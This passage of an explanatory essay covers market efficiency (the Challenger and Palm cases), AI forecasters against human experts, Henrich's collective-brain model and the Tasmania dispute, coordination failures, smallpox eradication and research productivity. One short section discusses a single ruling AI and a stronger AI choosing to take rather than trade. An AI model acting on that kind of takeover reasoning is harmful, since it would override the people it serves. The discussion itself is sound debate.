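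Maloney and Mulherin looked for anyone who had traded on inside knowledge and found no one. Thiokol's officers reported no trades that day, and the nearest sale by one of them came four weeks later. Junior managers and engineers didn't have to report their trades, so some of them may have traded. However, anyone who did trade on inside knowledge gained very little. Investors sold about $1.95 million of Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt, which saved them at most $113,575 in total. Somebody who knew that the other three firms weren't to blame could have bought their shares as they fell and sold them at the close for a gain of 0.5 percent, less than the Dow Jones index's 1.1 percent rise that day.

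Alternatively, floor traders may have pieced the answer together from one another's behavior. They could see who was selling Thiokol and how urgently, and they could telephone someone who understood rockets. The halt also showed everyone which of the four stocks had lost its buyers. If so, Hayek's mechanism produced a forecast, with most traders learning from the price and very few knowing the reason. This explanation is plausible, but the trading records can't confirm it.

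### Chance and hindsight

Thiokol's shares may have fallen the furthest of the four companies' shares by chance. Information Transfer Economics' *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016) simulated four share prices that take the same shock and then move at random, and found that the real prices were consistent with the simulation. If chance explains the fall, nobody had worked out the cause of the explosion.

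One of the four stocks had to fall furthest, and by luck alone it would belong to the company at fault a quarter of the time. Thiokol was also the most likely to fall furthest even if it wasn't at fault, because it got 18 percent of its sales from NASA, compared with 9 to 12 percent for the others. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this difference would explain a fall of about 4.5 percent. That leaves about 7.4 points unexplained, roughly four times the stock's usual daily standard deviation. On an ordinary day, a gap that large would practically rule out chance. But if prices were three times as volatile as usual after the explosion, the gap would be an unremarkable 1.3 standard deviations. The other three stocks swung wildly before lunch but finished within about a point of each other, which suggests that little of the noise remained by the close, though three stocks are a small sample.

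Thiokol's price stayed down for the next two months, but this is only weak evidence that the initial fall reflected real information. A random fall has no tendency to reverse itself, and by February newspapers were giving investors good reasons not to buy.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. Economists retell the Challenger story because the loser turned out to be the culprit. If Martin Marietta had fallen by 12 percent, few people would remember what its shares did that day. Suppose there had been 20 disasters with four suspects each, and that prices picked a suspect at random every time. The chance of at least one correct pick would be

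$$1 - 0.75^{20} \approx 99.7\%$$

and that one would get into the textbooks. A fair test would list the disasters first and then count the hits. Maloney and Mulherin point to something close to this, a 1989 study of airline crashes by Mark Mitchell and Maloney, which they read as showing that stock markets are good at detecting fault. The Challenger case on its own is suggestive, and probably more than luck, but it is weaker than its reputation.

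### A profitable company priced below zero

The Palm sale is much less open to dispute, because the test is arithmetic. 3Com owned all of Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the remaining shares to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Lamont and Thaler (2003) studied the sale in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*

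Palm sold its shares at $38, and they closed the first day at $95.06. A 3Com share therefore carried a claim to about $145 worth of Palm. It also carried a claim to the rest of 3Com, a profitable network-equipment business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Yet 3Com closed at $81.81, having fallen by 21 percent that day. The implied value of everything 3Com owned apart from Palm was

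$$81.81 - 1.525 \times 95.06 \approx -63$$

dollars a share, or about −$22 billion in all. A shareholder can't lose more than the share cost, so no business can be worth less than nothing to the people who hold its shares. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times explained the problem to their readers the next day. The value stayed negative for 47 trading days.

Palm wasn't an isolated case. Lamont and Thaler found 18 similar share sales between 1996 and 2000, and in six of them the parent company's remaining business clearly had a negative price at some point.

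### Why nobody corrected it

In principle, correcting the prices was an easy way to make money. An investor buys 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181. She also borrows 152.5 shares of Palm and sells them for $14,497 (a short sale), which leaves her with $6,316. When 3Com distributes its Palm shares, she receives 152.5 of them, returns them to the lender, and still owns 100 shares in what is left of 3Com. If enough people did this, their trades would raise 3Com's price and lower Palm's until the opportunity disappeared.

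The difficulty was finding Palm shares to borrow. The public held only a twentieth of them. Brokers and institutions that controlled much of the stock had generally agreed not to lend it right away, and small investors rarely lend shares. Many owners held Palm for only a few days, and when a lender sells, the borrower has to return the shares and look for a new lender. If the price had risen by then, she might take a loss on a bet that would eventually have paid off.

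Short sellers matter because without them the price depends only on the keenest buyers. Suppose 1,000 people value a share at amounts spread evenly from $10 to $110, each will buy at most one, and there are 100 shares. The hundred keenest buyers get them, and the price is $100, although the average opinion is $60. If short sellers borrow and resell enough shares to put 400 in buyers' hands, the price drops to $70 without anyone changing their opinion, because less keen buyers are needed to buy the extra shares.

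This is roughly what happened to Palm. Short sales amounted to 19 percent of the publicly traded shares in the first month, 45 percent in the second and 148 percent by mid-July. The figure can exceed 100 because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short selling grew, the negative value shrank and then vanished.

It is still odd that anyone paid $95 for a Palm share when they could have got one for less by buying 3Com. Some buyers may not have known about the cheaper route, and others may have ignored it because they planned to sell within the week to someone more enthusiastic.

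### Spotting an error, predicting it and profiting from it

An estimate is epistemically efficient if you can't tell in advance in which direction it is wrong. On Palm's first day of trading, any newspaper reader could tell that the gap between the two prices was too low. It was −$63, and it had to be at least zero by the time 3Com handed over the shares.

But the arithmetic showed only that the two prices couldn't both be right, not whether Palm was too expensive or 3Com too cheap. The prices of options, which give the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, helped to answer that. Two weeks after the sale, Palm traded at $55.25, while options implied a price of about $39. 3Com's share price also implied a little under $39 for Palm, if the rest of 3Com was worth only its cash. So Palm was the overpriced one. An investor who spotted the error and simply bought 3Com, as the cheap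 way to own Palm, would have lost 17 percent by the eve of the distribution, while Palm itself lost 61 percent.

Someone who knew all of this still couldn't make much money from it, because borrowing Palm shares cost too much. Lamont did profit from a few brief openings in the options market, though he and Thaler suspect that these were too small for anyone to invest millions in. They conclude that the market met only one of two tests of efficiency, because it offered no free lunch but set the wrong price.

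The common argument that share prices must be right, because otherwise somebody would get rich by correcting them, holds only where correcting them is cheap, as the Palm case shows. The case also suggests that shares that are hard to borrow should be overpriced more often than underpriced, because anyone with money can buy an underpriced share, but selling an overpriced one short requires a willing lender. Most large companies' shares are easy to borrow, which is somewhat reassuring, but Lamont and Thaler are still concerned because many professional investors either aren't allowed to sell short or choose not to. Those who thought internet shares were absurdly expensive in 1999 mostly didn't bet against them.

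After the Challenger explosion, analysts at several brokerages called the fall in Thiokol's shares an overreaction. They were apparently mistaken, since the shares didn't regain the lost ground over the following two months. The engineers, however, could have predicted an error in the price before the launch. If one of them thought there was a 10 percent chance of a failure that would lower the shares by 12 percent, he would have considered the price 1.2 percent too high. That is less than the stock moved on an ordinary day. Someone can predict an error in a price without having much reason to trade on it, and the price then never reflects what he knows.

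### Good prices for badly run firms

Arbital holds that the share prices of large corporations are efficient but the corporations aren't, and notes that a share price often falls sharply after the company does something stupid. Both can be true because a share price is an estimate of what the company will be worth given the decisions its managers will probably make, including the bad ones.

Suppose a board must choose between plan A, which would make the company worth $100 a share, and plan B, which would make it worth $60. If investors think that each is equally likely, the price is

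$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 60 = 80$$

The board picks plan B and the price falls to $60. Both prices were the best available estimates, but neither stopped the board from wasting $40 a share. Thiokol's shares likewise gave no warning on the morning of the launch, and they fell only when it was too late to postpone.

The first half of Arbital's claim needs weakening after Palm, but the second half holds up well. 3Com sold 26.5 million Palm shares at $38, so at the first day's closing price it gave up about $1.5 billion. Tax rules would have let it sell almost four times as many shares and still distribute the rest tax-free. In its defense, $38 was the better estimate. Five months later, on the eve of the distribution, Palm was trading at about $37. (Technology shares in general had fallen by then, so some of this was luck.)

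### AI forecasters against crowds and experts

Until recently, only human experts and polls of forecasters seriously rivaled market prices. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced in February that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI systems, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

Its main test compares two teams on the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. One team combines the forecasts of ten professionals, and the other combines those of the ten best AI programs, or bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, where zero means equal accuracy. On this logarithmic scale, a score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported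 a score of −1.25 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the next score as −0.26, a gap between the teams far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of only the top ten, the score dropped to −12.08. Like Condorcet's voters, extra bots help only if they are reasonably good and don't all make the same mistakes. Many bots run on the same few language models and read the same news, so they are likely to share mistakes.

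Others compare AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with them on its benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists this problem as a caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts that autumn.

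Then, on 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The professionals kept a nominal lead in the summer result, and the scoring may explain part of the difference. Metaculus averages a Cup entrant's score over the life of each question, which rewards those who keep updating their forecasts, and a program can do that around the clock. Its tournaments for bots don't require updates. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

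Stories of AI profits deserve the same suspicion as the Challenger story. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million, about 55,000 times his stake, in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If a million people each started with $35 and kept betting everything at fair odds, about 18 would get that far by luck. His result was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so we can't tell from it alone whether his software is any good.

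The most relevant comparison here is between AI and the market price. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current price or crowd forecast before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tests whether they improved on it. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the figure they were shown, and none reliably did better. One AI system and the superforecasters' combined forecast came closest to doing so. Because the test covered so many forecasters at once, it could detect only a large edge, so a small one may exist. Still, on this evidence, those prices were close to epistemically efficient relative to the best human and AI forecasters.

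Forecasting bots don't pass the same test as easily. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results, reports that applying one fixed formula to all of the bots' probabilities made them more accurate. If a formula that uses no information about the questions can improve the forecasts, the errors are biased in a predictable direction.

The distinction may fade as the bots become traders. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic says that some customers already use its forecasts when they trade. If AI forecasts are good, trading on them should make prices more accurate and so harder for the next AI to beat. But better forecasts would not correct the price of a share like Palm, because investors already knew the price was wrong and could not borrow enough shares to bet against it.

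Better forecasts of this kind wouldn't necessarily help the board choose between plans A and B either, because it needs to know what the company would be worth under each plan. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such "if" questions about a year before the article and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought the best human forecasters were still ahead.

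## Civilization as a problem solver, and the dispute over Tasmania's tools

Firms and markets are parts of a larger system, which some writers call superintelligent. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) updates a book Duettmann wrote with Mark Miller, a computer scientist, and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on new technologies. The three describe civilization as a problem-solving superintelligence that already serves human interests.

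Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, defends the word "intelligence" with a thought experiment from papers that Miller wrote with the engineer Eric Drexler in the 1980s. Someone passes problems into a sealed box through a window and offers rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy but do little else. A box with a clever person inside solves many more problems, and a box that holds an industrial civilization solves vastly more than that. By this test, civilization far outdoes both any person and the hunter-gatherers of Bostrom's Pleistocene baseline. But the test assumes an outsider who chooses the problems, and civilization has no such outsider, so a high score doesn't show that civilization works on the right problems.

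The evidence that civilization solves problems is mostly about poverty. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day (adjusted for prices), and by 2015 about one in ten did. World population grew from roughly 1.1 billion to 7.4 billion over the same period, so the number of people above that line rose from about 100 million to more than 6 billion. Foresight Institute's *1. FOREWORD* adds that the decline sped up after 1980.

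These figures are good evidence that life improved, though the 1820 figure is a rough reconstruction. They are weaker evidence of the cause. Much of the fall after 1980 happened in China, where the government began to let farmers sell their surplus. That fits the book's emphasis on free exchange, but the government also kept a great deal of coercive power.

The book's explanation is voluntary cooperation. People usually agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so a society in which anyone can refuse tends to move toward outcomes that help some people and harm no one. Property, contracts and prices let strangers link such deals into long chains without knowing one another's reasons, as the buyers and sellers in Hayek's tin market do. Courts, individual rights and divided government stop the powerful from taking what they want. But this argument, like the efficiency score for markets,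 leaves out harm to outsiders.

### Why the book opposes a single ruling AI

Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* concludes that AI should add to civilization instead of replacing it. Many AI systems would join as specialists, each too small to overrule the rest, under checks and balances like those in the U.S. Constitution. The book opposes a single AI that runs the world, even a well-meaning one. People have disagreed for thousands of years about what is good, so nobody could say what such a ruler should want. A nuclear-armed state could also strike first if it merely believed a rival was about to build one.

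The danger of a first strike seems real whether or not voluntary cooperation works as well as the book says. It is harder to argue from history that AI systems will keep cooperating with people, because the people in that history had roughly equal abilities and needed one another. Orangutans are a discouraging precedent, since people don't trade with them and mostly clear their forests. Economists can correctly reply that a party who is worse at everything still gains from trade by doing whatever it is least bad at, but nothing guarantees that the gain will be enough to live on, or that the stronger party will choose to trade when it could simply take what it wants.

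### How a population can know more than its members

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the behavioral scientist Michael Muthukrishna explain where so much knowledge came from with the idea of a collective brain, their term for a population whose members learn from one another.

One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains chemicals that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then let the solids stand for a couple of days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves enough poison to do harm over years. A cook who skipped the extra steps would save hours and notice nothing wrong. Henrich argues that no one designed this routine, and that people arrived at it by copying successful households without knowing why it worked.

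Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the idea into a model. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person around. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. In a large population, somebody will probably surpass the old expert, and the next generation copies that person instead. In a small population, there may be nobody who does, and skill declines a little with each generation.

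The simple form of Price's equation used for companies assumed faithful copying. Henrich adds copying errors and gets

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in average skill per generation and $N$ is the number of learners in contact with one another. The typical copy falls short of the expert by $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how much the copies vary. Varied mistakes help, since some of them turn out to be improvements.

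Suppose making a fishing net has $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, so that only about one copy in 3,000 is better than the original. With 4,000 learners, the chance that at least one surpasses the expert is 74 percent, and average skill rises by 0.87 per generation. With 800 learners, the chance is 24 percent, and average skill falls by 0.74. The break-even point is about 1,670 learners. For a throwing club, which is easier to copy ($\alpha = 5$), it is only about 83, so people would keep improving their clubs in either population. The model predicts that a shrinking population will lose its hardest skills while keeping or even improving its easy ones.

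Population has a fairly weak effect in this formula, because each tenfold increase in learners adds the same 2.3 to the gain per generation. (Whether accumulated knowledge also makes the next discovery come faster is a separate question, which the history of computer chips tests better.)

### What happened to Tasmania's tools

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. Aboriginal people walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, by his dating, and rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Drawing on the archaeologist Rhys Jones, Henrich says the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items when Europeans arrived, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. He estimates that about 800 of some 4,000 Tasmanians would have been learning any one craft.

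His list of missing technologies includes bone tools, fitted winter clothing, fishhooks, nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs. But he writes that Tasmanians "lost, or never developed" them, and a technology they never developed is not evidence of decline.

Bone tools are the clearest loss. At Rocky Cape, in the northwest, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and 15 for every one in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became smaller and finer, which fits the prediction that easier skills can keep improving. Fish bones disappeared about 3,800 years ago, which Henrich took to mean that people had stopped fishing. Another archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that this doesn't explain why seal bones continue after the fish bones stop.

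The written record needs to be read with care because colonists produced most of it while they were taking the island by force, and later writers used the supposed simplicity of Tasmanian life to present its people as inferior and bound to die out. They did not, and their descendants live in Tasmania today. Jones wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind", an idea Henrich rejects. In his model, everyone has the same mental abilities, and any loss results from the number of people in contact.

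Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that there was any general decline. They say that bone points are the only artifacts we know Tasmanians gave up, and that these were easy to make: break a long bone and rub the end on a rough surface. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and passed on a rich body of songs, dances and stories. If harder skills disappear first, bone points should have outlasted most of these practices.

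The two sides even describe the same boats differently. Henrich calls them crude canoe-rafts that swimmers had to pull along, while Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the complex things Tasmanians made. Settling which skills were harder would require measuring $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Henrich hoped archaeologists would estimate them by having people learn the old techniques, but both sides mostly judge difficulty by inspection.

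Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they had better uses for their time. One archaeologist argued that grease and ochre protected skin from the cold better than clothing did, and another that seals and seabirds made fishing unnecessary. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, about ten degrees farther south, where foragers hunted many of the same kinds of animals. Their equipment included sewn capes, fishing nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that a cold coast makes such tools useless, but it is less convincing as evidence that population was the cause, because two places can differ in many ways.

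According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, the anthropologist Dwight Read objected that some small populations maintain very complex technology, and Henrich replied to him. Both sides can use the example of the Inughuit of northwest Greenland, who made elaborate Arctic equipment although they numbered only a few hundred. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, and the group then went without kayaks and bows for about forty years, until Inuit migrants from Baffin Island taught them to make both again. So a small group can preserve difficult skills for a long time, but a sudden loss of experts may be hard to reverse without outside contact.

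### Do learners copy the best?

In Henrich's model, everyone learns from the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues point out that if people copy whatever is most common, or learn only from a parent, a larger population brings no advantage. Many studies of small societies find that children learn mainly from their parents.

Henrich had partly anticipated this. If people copy the expert only a share $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

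$$\Delta \bar{z} = p\left[-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)\right]$$

With $p = 0.1$, change is ten times slower, but the break-even population is still 1,670. The effect disappears only if nobody ever seeks out an expert. Research in Fiji found that villagers seek out successful people to learn about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Vaesen and colleagues accept this but cite societies where people learn in other ways.

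A better objection concerns practice time. A community that loses its best net-makers can practice more or accept slightly worse nets, and either way it still has nets. The result also depends on how "complex" is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less if the word means that a tool's parts depend heavily on one another, rather than that the tool is hard to copy. However, Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had earlier tested Henrich's model under more cautious assumptions and concluded that it largely held up. The mechanism therefore looks possible but not inevitable, and Tasmania is weak evidence for it because only one simple tool was clearly lost there.

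### Pacific islands and paper planes

Comparing many societies is a better test. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only 5.5 times as many kinds of tools, a slow increase like that of a logarithm. Contact may matter too. Yap, with under 5,000 people and frequent contact with other islands, had 43 kinds, while the more isolated Manus had 28 for 13,000 people. But the well-connected Trobriand Islands had only 19 kinds for 8,000 people.

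Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern among 40 farming and herding groups. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies, including these two, that compared population with at least one rival explanation. The other six found no effect of population. In four of those six, only a risky environment predicted complex tools, perhaps because people who will go hungry if a hunt fails put more effort into their equipment. Larger societies also have more full-time specialists, such as blacksmiths, so specialization might explain a link between population and tools.

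Defenders of the population account, including Henrich, replied that the studies of hunter-gatherers treated each group as isolated when counting its members, although many groups learned constantly from their neighbors. $N$ is the number of people in contact, so a census of one band can greatly underestimate it. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Henrich et al*, dismissed the Tasmanian effect as a red herring. The defenders describe the model correctly, but their reply makes it harder to test. Anyone can explain away a small group with complex tools by supposing that it had more outside contact than the records show, so the theory needs independent measurements of contact.

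Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of group size experimentally by having people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made tools for points over repeated rounds. Between rounds they could see everyone's scores and choose one player's design to study. In larger groups, the tools deteriorated less, players improved them more often, and both kinds were more likely to stay in use.

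*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result from an experiment with 543 students and paper planes. In each chain of eight "generations", students studied the planes of one, two or four predecessors before building their own. Others worked alone and built eight planes in a row. From the first generation to the last, flight distance rose by 1.21 meters in chains with one predecessor and by 1.38 meters for people working alone. It rose by a negligible 0.22 meters with two predecessors and fell by 0.23 meters with four.

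The larger groups did produce better planes to copy at the start. But students had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, and Fay and colleagues found that they copied less accurately as the number of planes grew. Derex's players could go straight to the best design. The two results are compatible if extra people help only when learners can find the best example without studying everyone else's. Writing, schools and search engines make that easier, so the conditions for a collective brain may be much better now than they were on any prehistoric island. Neither experiment used groups close to 800 people, so the results support the mechanism but don't confirm Henrich's thresholds.

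The critics dispute that population size explains when a society's knowledge grows beyond what any member understands, but they don't deny that this growth happens. The argument for civilization's quality as an intelligence, meaning its ability to reach results no individual could, therefore doesn't depend on who is right about Tasmania.

### Competition that nobody wants

A civilization can be very good at making fishing nets and still empty the sea. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander collected cases in which competition pushes everyone toward an outcome that nobody wants. (Moloch is a god who demands child sacrifice, and Alexander takes him from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.)

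One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. A filter that costs $300 a month would stop a farm's waste. If $k$ farms have no filter, the monthly profits are

$$\text{with a filter: } 700 - k, \qquad \text{without a filter: } 1{,}000 - k.$$

If everyone filters, everyone earns $700. But any single farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from the damage his own waste does to him. He is better off doing this whatever the others do. When they all reason this way, profits return to zero, even though each farmer is optimizing well.

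Duettmann answers some of Alexander's other examples. He compares ruthless markets to natural selection. She replies that prey runs from predators, while shops advertise for customers because both sides gain from a sale. He argues that students, employers and colleges are trapped in a competition for prestige whether or not anyone learns anything. She replies that a degree still signals ability and comes with useful friends, and that people who dislike the system can build a rival, such as the Thiel Fellowship, which pays promising students to leave college and start companies.

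That reply works when dissatisfied people can go elsewhere. The fish farmers can't, because no one can sell clean water to only some of the farms on a lake. They could sign a contract to filter, and Duettmann puts much of her hope in better contracts. But any group of more than 300 farmers would gain by filtering together even if the other farms kept polluting. A farmer who refuses to sign can therefore expect the rest to go ahead without him, in which case he would earn $999 and they would each earn $699. If enough farmers hold out for that reason, there is no agreement.

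People sometimes solve such problems without a ruler. Duettmann describes villages in the Swiss canton of Valais where everyone may take water from a shared stream in return for a few days of maintenance a year. The villagers know one another, and the mountains keep strangers out. She admits that large groups find this much harder, and that some of the biggest problems arise when everyone would prefer another state of the world but can't coordinate to reach it.

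*Gaming the Future* nevertheless treats the lack of a common goal as a strength. Because its members never have to agree, such a system can't commit them all to the same mistake, and they can restrain any member that becomes dangerous. Alexander, by contrast, expects competition to eventually eliminate everything people value that doesn't help them compete. He thinks only a single power that shares human values, which he calls a Gardener, could prevent this permanently.

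The book and Alexander disagree mainly about which failure is worse. A bad Gardener might be impossible to remove, while a government can sometimes stop a harmful race, for example by fining farmers who don't filter. This favors the book's caution as long as some authority can act before the damage is permanent, but Alexander's case is stronger if the race is between governments, because no authority above them can impose a fine.

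### How countries got rid of smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before governments deliberately eradicated it. The Soviet virologist Viktor Zhdanov proposed worldwide eradication to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958. Progress was slow until 1967, when the WHO began an intensified campaign under the American doctor Donald Henderson. The disease was then spreading within 31 countries. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the world free of smallpox in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million.

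Vaccination has the same structure as the lake. If each patient would infect five others in a population without immunity, the disease dies out once a share

$$1 - \frac{1}{5} = 80\%$$

of people are immune. As that point approaches, each person has less reason to accept a sore arm and a small risk from the vaccine. Countries depend on one another too. If each of the 31 had an independent 95 percent chance of eliminating the disease, all of them would succeed only about 20 percent of the time, and one failure could reinfect the rest. The campaign therefore couldn't leave the poorest countries to manage alone.

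The biology of smallpox helped the campaign a great deal. The virus has no animal host, so animals could not reinfect people once human cases ended. Nearly every patient has an obvious rash, and survivors are usually immune for life. By the late 1960s health workers also had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a cheap forked needle that was quick to learn. In eastern Nigeria, a team under William Foege ran short of vaccine and concentrated on vaccinating the people around each known case. This stopped outbreaks without mass vaccination, and the campaign adopted the method widely.

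The politics were unusually favorable as well. Countries without smallpox still paid for vaccination and border checks, so they would save money if it disappeared everywhere. The goal of zero cases was also easy to state, measure and agree on. The polio campaign shows how much these conditions matter. It began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, but missed that date by decades. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices a case.

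Smallpox eradication is partly a success for voluntary cooperation, because no world government ordered it and both Cold War rivals contributed. But the historian Paul Greenough documented that campaign teams in India and Bangladesh vaccinated some people by force in the 1970s.

The shared goal was also narrow. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, the country also produced smallpox virus by the ton for use in war.

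## Computer chips and why civilization has not had an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in a system's abilities would bring the next one sooner. A civilization can get rid of smallpox without becoming any faster at solving its next problem. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace asked why organizations haven't exploded. If anything that reaches superhuman intelligence is likely to explode, and organizations have been superhuman for a long time, they should have done so already. She pointed out that the usual argument for an explosion doesn't depend on the system being software, so anyone who expects one from an AI but not from a company needs to explain the difference. She thought such explanations weren't hard to find, but that people should work them out.

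Another participant imagined an organization that discovers a drug to make its members think better, or a way for them to share information and discard bad ideas faster. It would need a huge head start, because rivals would copy whatever worked. Grace replied that this confused two questions. An organization might rapidly become much smarter even if its rivals kept up, and she was asking about the rapid improvement. A single drug wouldn't be enough, since an explosion takes many improvements in a row.

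### Organizations as self-improving intelligences

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that organizations already improve their own intelligence. The post counts both people and computers as parts of an organization. A company that can raise money can buy more computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research, all of which help it think.

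The post answers objections from the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser. He argued that no organization matches people at everything people do, since a firm that drills oil wells well is no good at composing music. He also argued that the brains inside an organization have to fit into skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. According to the post, only skills that serve an entity's goals should count, and many organizations already use warehouses full of computers. The point about warehouses is good, but the standard based on goals is too loose, because it would also count a chess program as superintelligent, since a chess program has no use for music either.

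The title suggests that all this is reassuring, presumably because organizations have been improving themselves for centuries and people are still here, but that argument doesn't appear in the post. The post ends with the worry that some organizations may have motives so unlike human ones that they are "mean". The argument would also hold only if AI improves itself no more strongly than organizations do, which is the point in dispute.

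The first commenter objected that organizations are very different from potential AIs and suffer from severe diminishing returns, where each addition helps less than the last. Someone answered that organizations rule the world anyway. Another reader thought every system with many parts has this problem, since doubling the processors in a computer cluster doesn't double its speed. A programmer replied that some systems come close to doubling. In a well-designed database spread over many machines, the work of handling $n$ items grows as $n \log n$, so going from a million items to a billion raises the work per item by only half. But many problems don't split up as easily, and signals between distant machines can't travel faster than light, a limit that high-speed trading firms have already run into.

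The best reply came from a commenter who argued that diminishing returns prove very little on their own. The commenter recalled that, by one count, scientific achievement per person had been falling since about the 1890s, yet people accomplished an extraordinary amount in that time. Compared with hunter-gatherers, the commenter wrote, "we might as well be a Singularity". Whether a system has an intelligence explosion depends on how its gains from each improvement compare with the growing difficulty of the next, which has to be measured.

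### Eighteen times as many researchers

Computer chips are a good case to measure because they help people design better chips. Engineers lay out and test new chips with software that runs on older ones, and nobody could place billions of transistors by hand. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for more than four decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. The design tools kept getting better throughout that time, but the doublings didn't come any faster.

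The industry had to work harder and harder just to keep the pace steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much harder. (Nicholas Bloom also worked on the experiment in Indian textile mills.) They treat growth as a product of two factors:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

For chips, the growth rate stayed at about 35 percent a year. The effective number of researchers is the research spending of the industry's main firms divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so spending on equipment counts as the number of researchers the same money would have hired. By 2014 this number was more than 18 times as high as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor, or almost 7 percent a year. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years.

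They found a similar pattern in crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole, which has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. In a follow-up cited by the research blog Nintil, the economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the method outside the United States and got the same general result.

### What counts as an idea

The factor of 18 depends on measuring progress in percentages. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues consider the case where each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Dividing by 18 gives a 64,000-fold *rise* in research productivity, and the same historical curve fits either definition.

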